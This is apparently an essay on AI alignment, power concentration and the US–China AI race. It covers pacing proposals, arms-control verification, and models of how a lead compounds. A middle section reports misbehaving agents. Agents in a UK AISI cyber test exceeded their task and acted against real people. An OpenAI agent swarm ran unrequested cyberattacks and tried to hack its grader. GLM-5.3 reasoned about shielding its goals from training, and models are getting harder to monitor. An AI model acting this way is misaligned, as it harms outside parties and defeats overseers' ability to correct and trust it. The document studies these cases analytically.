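A ruler could also manage with imperfect alignment. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if its goals would not lead it to misbehave in any physically possible situation, and practically aligned if its goals don't lead it to misbehave in the situations it actually encounters. A ruler needs only practical alignment. He can also tolerate failures that nobody else would accept, such as an AI that ruins a province while carrying out his orders.

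Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a dictator's AI turns on him. He has an even chance of avoiding this for 69 years, which is long enough for one dictator's rule but not for permanent lock-in. If he used the AI to make later versions safer, the risk might fall. If it started at 1% and shrank by a tenth every year, the total risk over all future time would be only about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a ruler could start with imperfect alignment and establish permanent rule, provided that alignment kept improving.

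MIRI would dispute that the risk changes so smoothly. A ruler might use weaker systems safely for ten years and then lose everything to the first one able to overpower him. The reply is therefore strongest for a ruler who stops upgrading his AI once it can keep him in power, though he could stop only if nobody else was catching up.

### Whether obedience is an easier target than good values

Perhaps a ruler could avoid the problem of values by building an AI that defers to him. As Carlsmith points out, a house-cleaning robot doesn't need to know its owner's political opinions. An AI could shut down or ask for guidance whenever it met a situation its designers had not planned for. Carlsmith also discusses intent alignment, the researcher Paul Christiano's term for an AI that tries to do what a person wants and treats its view of what the person wants as a hypothesis. Companies have a commercial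 reason to work on this, because customers want AI that does what they ask.

This answers much of the dialogue. An AI that asks before it cuts down the redwoods doesn't need a complete model of its owner. Joe is right that constant questions would slow the AI down, and in a close race its owner might lose the lead as a result. But an owner who already had a decisive advantage would have time to answer them. The harder problem is that he might approve plans he didn't understand, so that in practice the AI would decide what happened.

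It is a weaker answer to MIRI. Developers would still have to instil the dispositions to ask for guidance and accept shutdown, and the system might have reasons to get rid of them. Obedience may be simpler to describe than good values, but MIRI argues that developers can't reliably instil either.

Participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether it would be easier to align AI with a company executive or with broadly human values. One expected AI to end up aligned by default with the heads of the companies that build it, because obedience makes it more valuable to them. Another thought loyalty to one executive would be harder to instil, since it is harder to justify and an AI that could modify itself might drop it. The second argument assumes a superintelligence would keep only the goals it could justify, which nobody has shown.

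### What late 2026 shows about alignment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models before their release, stated in December 2026 that "Alignment is not solved". According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers still cannot guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, which makes oversight even more important.

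Oversight depends on monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. One common way to monitor an agent is to have a second AI review its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

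The concern applies to current systems too. In August, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector in which agents did things during tests that their operators had not intended. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and by October it had tightened its security enough to resume most of its work.

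Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has changed its plans partly for these reasons. For years its main aim was to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Models increasingly reason without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team is developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. It also investigates why models have misbehaved, and Lindsey reports a growing need for such work.

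In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) studied GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, for the safety organisation Apollo Research. They found that it occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its present actions might shape later models through training. A misaligned model could use such reasoning to behave well until training was over and keep its real goals. In the examples they found, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting goals that its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect that this reasoning developed from the model's efforts to earn rewards during training, and they urge developers who see it in their own models to disclose it.

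This evidence partly supports the alignment-first position. The owners of the best AI can't assume that it will do what they intend, and they may find it increasingly hard to notice when it doesn't. But the evidence is weak that a would-be ruler would die with everyone else. An agent that goes beyond its task hasn't necessarily formed a lasting plan of its own, and none of these systems is a superintelligence. Much of the evidence is also about detecting misbehaviour, which can become harder even while models behave better.

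The findings make better monitoring more urgent also for people who worry most about concentration of power. An inspector who can't tell whether a model is misaligned will probably struggle to spot a secret loyalty. A model that protected its goals from further training might also protect a loyalty that a plotter had put there.

### Whether the question of who controls AI can wait

Joe would rather solve alignment first and then settle whom AI should serve, but companies may already be settling some of that. Anthropic expects its document on Claude's behaviour to change, and OpenAI writes a similar one for models up to three months ahead. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research group Forethought, argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If so, a decision made now about whether a model should refuse an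 illegal order from its owner could still matter when superintelligence arrives.

Readers of the older LessWrong post debated which of two hypothetical buttons to press. One would make every government commit to cooperating on AI but leave alignment research where it is. The other would give you a program that could align an AI but leave everyone else as they are. One participant chose cooperation because having the program would not make a company use it. Another chose the program because governments might cooperate and still fail to solve alignment.

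Both buttons leave part of the problem unsolved. Alignment has to work by the time someone builds a superintelligence, but that doesn't mean all effort should go into alignment research until then. Researchers might run out of time unless governments or companies slow down. Joe himself talks of stalling what he calls the "death race" long enough to align AI.

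## The race between states: whether to lead it or stop it

A country that slows down its AI companies to give researchers time to work on alignment may lose its lead to a country that doesn't. In practice, this worry is about the United States and China. In response, some people want the United States to have a long enough lead to allow caution, while others want both countries to stop.

### A lead as room for caution

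Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance, and he feared that a dictatorship with that power could last forever. He also thought a lead would make the technology safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts his argument that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to spend longer on alignment during an intelligence explosion, and that Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

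Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a similar case in more detail. The company wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, when it expects AI to transform the economy and the balance of military power. It estimated the American lead at several months or more when the paper came out. It dislikes the word "race" because it expects a contest with no finish line.

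The argument is partly about who would hold the lead. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, and better AI could end its dependence on human enforcers. The argument is also about safety. If Chinese companies are close behind, Anthropic expects American companies to release models before testing them properly, and governments to delay regulation for fear of losing ground. A clear lead would give democracies time to set rules.

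The paper's evidence on safety is mostly about Chinese developers. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese companies take fewer precautions against misuse. They don't show that a close race makes companies careless, though that is plausible. A lead over China would do nothing about the race among American companies, which could still cut corners to beat each other.

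Anthropic thinks the lead is achievable because China is short of chips. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, a Chinese chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

The paper doesn't explain how it converts chips into months, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the compute of the leading developers grows fourfold a year. A country with an eleventh as much compute would be ln 11 / ln 4 years behind, or about 21 months. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and both countries got them at once, the delay would shrink to ln 11 / ln 12 years, or just under 12 months.

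All of this assumes that the controls work. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close by smuggling American chips, renting them in data centres abroad, and training their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. In one smuggling case, prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July the company was warning that distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap quickly. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as undecided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and considered something in between the most likely outcome.

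### Slowing down without falling behind

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One is that progress has accelerated sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing.

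The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk.

Companies would still train new models under his plan, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He proposes three steps:

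1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic has committed to this already.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help because it is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

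Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a follow-up essay adds principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Amodei still wants the United States to stay ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his view that, without an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects would overtake them and might then lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily. The essay therefore also calls for the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them.

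The two requests go together because, without China's cooperation, the United States can gain only as much time for safety work as the length of its lead. Suppose it is 12 months ahead and China keeps up its present pace. If American companies stop completely, China catches up in 12 months. If they go at half speed, China needs 24 months, but in that time the Americans make only 12 months' worth of progress. Either way, they gain 12 months for safety work and have no lead left. The lead of a year or two that Anthropic's paper asks for would therefore give a year or two for safety work, while a lead of several months would give several months.

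The limit is looser if China's pace depends on America's. If Chinese companies keep up largely by distilling American models, as Anthropic maintains, they would slow down when the Americans did, and there would be less reason to fear that a slowdown would put China in front. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could pace AI alone for a similar reason, since the need for coordination rests on the idea that China would otherwise overtake it.

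### The critics of pacing

Some critics thought Amodei was conceding too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had said that whoever wins AI wins.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. A researcher pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. State media have their own reasons to attack export controls, but Xiang describes the plan accurately.

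Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in AI becomes military domination. A country can lead in cyberattack, robotics, factory automation or benchmark scores, and a different country may lead in each. A country that leads in AI still needs minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and supply lines to build a fleet of AI-driven drones. A lead matters militarily only if it lets one side do something that the other can't detect, counter or recover from, and if that ability lasts beyond the next model release.

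He also argues that the essay contradicts itself, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when discussing safety but assumes that China could control it as a weapon. This contradiction is less serious than it looks, because Amodei mentions both possibilities for China, and either would be bad for everyone else. But the argument about domination does have a gap, and to fill it Amodei would need to say which capabilities matter and how far behind the United States could safely fall.

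Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why an AI company should design the rules at all. He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who work at Anthropic for a fraction of what its employees earn would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the result to look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's fraudulent accounts.

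Amodei calls on governments to make his first step compulsory for other companies, which would solve part of this problem. It would still leave open who appoints and pays the evaluators, and who decides what pace is too fast. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both companies and governments. That would remove the conflict of interest, but the assembly would still need governments to enforce its decision.

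The software developer Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to the reasoning that pacing shares with open racing. He is answering Scott Alexander, the blogger who invented Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of others as they can, work on making it safe, and release it just before reckless competitors catch up. Vitalik thinks this is equivalent to a nationalist call for dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys. The plans differ in how the leader uses the time it gains, but under either one a rival would, at least at first, see an opponent getting further ahead and promising to use its lead well.

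### How the case for racing turns against itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that any state with a good reason to race to build superintelligence has an even better reason not to. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and identify three dangers that follow from them.

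The first is war. To be decisive, a superintelligence would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other. A rival that expected to lose this protection might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, so there would be no need to race against it. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might think it could win the race, but only if the race was so close that nobody had time for safety.

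The second danger is losing control of the AI. If capabilities improved gradually, other states would probably keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage most likely requires very rapid improvement. Rapid improvement also leaves the least time to develop ways to control the system, and any system able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat its makers' army.

The third is the loss of democracy. The company, project leader or officials in charge of an American superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. Designing an AI to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders would take time and public debate, which a secret race would not allow.

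This argument is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who makes the first assumption explicitly. It is less of a problem for Anthropic, which expects a long contest without a final winner, because China has less reason to start a war over a lead that is useful but never decisive. But advocates of racing must then accept that a Chinese lead wouldn't be decisive either. That would make it less dangerous, and Amodei's warning that China could militarily dominate democracies would be harder to defend.

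### Trust dilemmas and prisoner's dilemmas

One reply is that states will race even if everyone ends up worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs in each game. The trust dilemma payoffs come from their paper, and changing one number turns it into a prisoner's dilemma.

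| This state | Its rival | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, a state that is sure its rival is racing should race too, because racing earns it 1 and holding back earns it 0. If the rival holds back, a state earns 10 by also holding back. Racing instead earns it 12 in the prisoner's dilemma but only 2 in the trust dilemma, because the winner may start a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Mutual restraint is therefore stable in the trust dilemma, but so is mutual racing.

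A state doesn't need to be certain that its rival will hold back to do so itself. In the trust dilemma, restraint is the better choice when 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back. This simplifies to *p* > 1/9, or about 11%, which is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification could support an agreement.

In another, less encouraging example from their paper, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too. How much trust a state needs therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks its own project is. Evidence that superintelligence is hard to control would make an agreement easier, but a government that trusted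 its engineers to keep control would demand almost perfect verification.

Governments' goals also matter. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival. Such a state values victory no more than lasting safety, so any serious risk makes it prefer mutual restraint. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake might value victory at 12 or more. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", so the trust dilemma may be a better description of what American leaders ought to want than of what they do want.

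### Whether there is a race to stop

Rendall and colleagues also warn of three risks from a race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack to stop a rival's project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. Cyberattacks might not work. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an obvious intelligence explosion could cause similar alarm. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and it is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

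War could also come from confusion about who is ahead. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles and planes, and the tests for it are unreliable, so two countries might each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. A state that feared a sudden attack might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union partly automated its system for retaliation.

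The paper's main disagreement with Anthropic is about China. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they attribute much of the talk of a race to American technology companies. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars China has invested in AI and chips. Both could be right, because a government can spend heavily on useful AI without aiming at superintelligence. If China is doing that, a declared American race might prompt it to start racing too. Public behaviour is limited evidence, however, because a government racing in secret would also say little.

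Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's account of what happens after the United States wins. The United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either pressure China into accepting its safety rules or disarm China without intolerable losses. It would also have to want those safety rules, and they see little sign that the current administration does.

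### Large enough for caution, small enough not to provoke

A lead that gives one state time to be cautious may also look threatening to its rival. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, then a state with a 12-month lead has AI that can complete tasks about ten times as long as its rival's can, and a 24-month lead makes them about a hundred times as long. With a doubling time of seven months, the same leads would mean factors of about 3 and 11. So as progress speeds up, a lead that gives researchers the same amount of time looks more threatening. Bauschard warns that China might respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting against Taiwan or the American AI industry while it still could.

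Two cases suggest that a rival will tolerate a large lead if it thinks the lead is temporary. When America had a nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union expected to catch up, and it responded with espionage and a crash programme of its own rather than an attack. American chip controls have held China back for several years without causing a war, but nobody has yet claimed that they are about to make China defenceless.

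A leader might therefore stay well ahead if it convinced its rival that the lead would never become decisive. It could visibly use the lead to work on safety, let outsiders confirm that it had slowed down, and offer a deal that lets the rival catch up in some areas. Anthropic thinks China will be most willing to cooperate on safety when the American lead is large. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that the United States needs leverage and suggests threatening to throttle trade, but argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028 is a "commanding and expanding" American lead, which would look very much like permanent second place for China.

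So a safe lead may exist, but it would be temporary and the leader would have to give some of it away. That is closer to Amodei's essay than to Aschenbrenner's plan, and it depends on the third and hardest of Amodei's steps.

### Verifying a halt

Proposals to stop the race range from limits on the most advanced projects to the general halt MIRI wants. Katzke and Futerman would restrict only projects that aim at superintelligence, because they think an agreement covering all AI is impossible.

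Research suggests that arms control is rare partly because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn things that would help their side in a war. Arms control works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and isn't widely used in the economy. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argued in 2024 that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could provide further evidence.

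Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are doing. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2024. If, as Amodei reports, AI is starting to build its own successors across the industry, then superintelligence would come from commercial companies, whose chips can serve customers in the morning and run automated research in the afternoon. Inspectors would need to be inside the companies to tell which of these the chips were doing. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be a start, but neither government would want the other's inspectors close to its best algorithms.

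Verification would also get harder with time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, which would be easy to hide. A halt would slow this trend if it stopped the large experiments that produce new algorithms, but probably wouldn't end it. A halt could therefore more plausibly delay superintelligence for years than for decades. Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint safety research and in sharing any solution to alignment, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

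Political interest in an agreement has grown. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants the two governments to use their talks on AI to develop verification methods. Before a round of those talks in September, the Center for American Progress advised both sides to discuss the loss of control and the speed of development, but warned against expecting a treaty.

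### The power to enforce a halt

Katzke and Futerman think an agreement would need little enforcement, because a rational state would not want to break it and would know that a violation could lead to war. This follows from the payoffs they assume, but the argument fails if a government thinks its own project is safe or wants supremacy. Others expect that enforcing an agreement would require force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an airstrike. Some strategists would skip the treaty and rely only on threats of sabotage.

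Whether the enforcer would hold decisive power depends on how the halt works. If the United States and China police each other, neither gains such power, since each can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. But together they would decide what every other country could build. They would also keep their chips and their most advanced models, so whichever country was ahead when the halt began could restart with a lead if the halt collapsed. China would therefore have good reason to ask for limits on existing American computing power, not only on new models.

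Rendall and colleagues compare the idea of an international agency with a monopoly on advanced AI research to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. If such an agency built superintelligence, it would have the decisive advantage that halting the race was supposed to prevent, and whoever controlled the agency would control that advantage. An agency that only inspected data centres would be much less dangerous, but it would have to rely on the United States and China to punish violations, including their own.

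## Whether a narrow lead grows or shrinks

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of a few months could soon matter far more than it does today. She notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. But if AI speeds up AI research enormously, each company will make much more progress in the same few months. She thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI can do research as well as people will quickly build systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

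### The same months, a larger gap

If capability doubles every *D* months, a developer with a lead of *t* months is 2^(*t*/*D*) times as capable as its rival. With a three-month lead, it is 1.2 times as capable when capability doubles once a year, 1.8 times when it doubles every 3.6 months, and 8 times when it doubles every month.

These factors depend on how one measures capability. METR uses task length, which is convenient because it doubles fairly regularly. An AI that can finish tasks eight times as long might be far more than eight times as valuable if the longer tasks include designing its successor, but hardly more valuable to a customer who only needs short ones. So the formula is more useful for estimating how a gap changes than for estimating what the leader could do with it.

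### When the gap keeps growing

The formula takes the doubling time as given, but Cotra is worried about AI that shortens its own doubling time. A simple equation for this is

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*p*,

where *A* is capability, *c* sets the general pace of research, and *p* measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. If *p* is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long. If *p* is 1, they all take the same time, and if *p* is 1.5, each takes about 0.7 times as long.

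The table compares two developers who follow the same path three months apart, if the leader's capability is now doubling once a year. Each entry is the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

| *p* | Now | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 33 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 8.10 |

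When *p* is below 1, the ratio falls towards 1, so the follower almost catches up in capability even though it stays three months behind. When *p* is exactly 1, the ratio never changes. When *p* is above 1, capability rises without limit as a date *T* approaches. In that case, a lead of *τ* months gives a ratio of ((*T* − *t* + *τ*)/(*T* − *t*))^(1/(*p*−1)), which also grows without limit. In the table's last row, *T* is a little under 35 months away. Real capability can't become infinite, so growth would slow before *T*.

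Even in the last row, the follower goes through the same explosion three months after the leader. If capability then levels off, the gap closes again. An intelligence explosion would therefore give the leader an enormous advantage that lasts about as long as its original lead. To keep the advantage, the leader would have to use that time to hold the follower back, or already have something the follower lacks, such as more chips.

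Copying can also stop the gap from growing. Without copying, the logarithm of the ratio grows at about (*p* − 1)*g* while the gap is small, where *g* is the current growth rate of capability. If copying alone would shrink the gap at a rate *δ*, the gap widens only when (*p* − 1)*g* is greater than *δ*. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, *g* is about 2.3 a year. If copying halves the gap every six months, *p* has to be above 1.6 for the gap to grow. If copying takes five years to halve it, *p* only has to be above about 1.06.

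### Evidence on whether progress feeds on itself

Progress has sped up, but that alone doesn't show that *p* is above 1. Epoch AI, a research group, found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently starting with the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A single invention like this can raise *c* without changing *p*. The gap between two developers would then jump once and stay at its new size. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

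The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, a three-month lead covers as much progress as a lead of nearly six months did before.

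METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, though it calls this highly uncertain. This estimate supports a higher *p* more than the general trend does, because it suggests that improvements in AI are leading to further improvements. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

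The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the scores for Anthropic's older models are too low, or because its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so it isn't clear evidence that Anthropic is pulling away from them.

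Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be especially useful for estimating *p*. METR did report that it found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that the first step is much stronger than he had thought and the last a little stronger. The middle step depends on whether researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Anthropic doubled its pace without faster growth in compute, which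 rules out the strictest versions of the bottleneck argument. But a bottleneck could still appear later, and he thinks the loop could either speed up or slow down.

The strengths of the steps multiply, so one weak step can stop the acceleration. For example, doubling capability might double the supply of research labour, but doubling labour with the same chips raises total effort by only 41%, or half a doubling. Each doubling of cumulative effort would then have to produce more than two doublings of capability for *p* to exceed 1. If chips were no constraint, more than one doubling would be enough.

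Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even without an accelerating loop. If that full speedup multiplied today's pace, a doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to between 1.8 and 1.2 months. A three-month lead would then amount to a factor of 3.2 to 5.7. Cotra's argument therefore doesn't depend entirely on an intelligence explosion, though without one the gap would stop growing once research was fully automated.

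METR's data on task length allow a rough estimate of *p*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, compared with about one hour in March 2025, an increase of just under five doublings. If the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 over that period, *p* is about 1.2. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original doubling time as four months, which would put *p* at about 1.03. To stop the gap from growing, copying would have to halve it every year and a half if *p* is 1.2, but only about every ten years if *p* is 1.03. Both estimates of *p* may be too high, because they count one-off inventions and growing budgets as feedback.

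The tests also suggest where the loop might be weak. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding problems by checking its answers automatically, but checking whether it has chosen a good research direction is much harder. If people still have to make such choices, they will limit how fast the loop can run.

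### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

A leader might also pull away because it is richer. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a February report for the research organisation RAND, models competition between a leading bloc and a following one. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. The term concerns economic resources and doesn't imply that the leader could or would dominate anyone by force.

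The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, three mechanisms can make the gap grow:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up the leader's progress in AI.
- In a development flywheel, widespread use of AI generates data and experience that improve it, and better AI spreads further.
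- With a hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI and earn more.

The flywheel can widen the gap even if AI technology spreads to the follower. When hardware is plentiful, the gap grows if *ab* > *uv*. Here *a* is how strongly use improves the technology, *b* is how strongly better technology increases use, and *u* and *v* are the rates at which leads in technology and use would otherwise fade. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *b* are both 0.9 and *u* and *v* are both 0.2, so *ab* is 0.81, *uv* is 0.04, and the gap grows. But in practice the leader usually runs short of hardware as it uses more AI. Whether the lead lasts then depends on whether the leader's income pays for new hardware faster than its advantage fades.

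Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of parameters over 20 simulated years and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader's annual growth rate must be about 26 percentage points higher than the follower's to reach that ratio. A leader that rich could spend ten times the follower's entire annual income on hardware by investing a tenth of its own.

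Between 40% and 60% of runs reached this threshold, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In about a fifth of runs, the gap tended to close. In the rest it widened, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start had little effect on whether the gap grew, but it made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached the threshold, compared with 62% of runs with a 24-month one.

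Of the runs that reached the threshold, 96% involved self-reinforcing progress at the frontier. Only 82 reached it by accumulation alone, 80 of them through the hardware moat and two through the flywheel. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to reach the threshold at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

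The 40–60% figure depends on the range of assumptions sampled, so it isn't an estimate of how likely this outcome is. Sytsma drew the strength of frontier self-reinforcement evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, where a positive number means that a technological lead reinforces itself. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had an intelligence explosion built in. Of those, 1,942, or about 78%, reached the threshold, compared with about 5% of the rest. A 20% chance of self-reinforcement therefore implies about a 20% chance of the 100-fold gap, and an 80% chance implies about 63%. Most of the disagreement is over *p* and the speed of copying.

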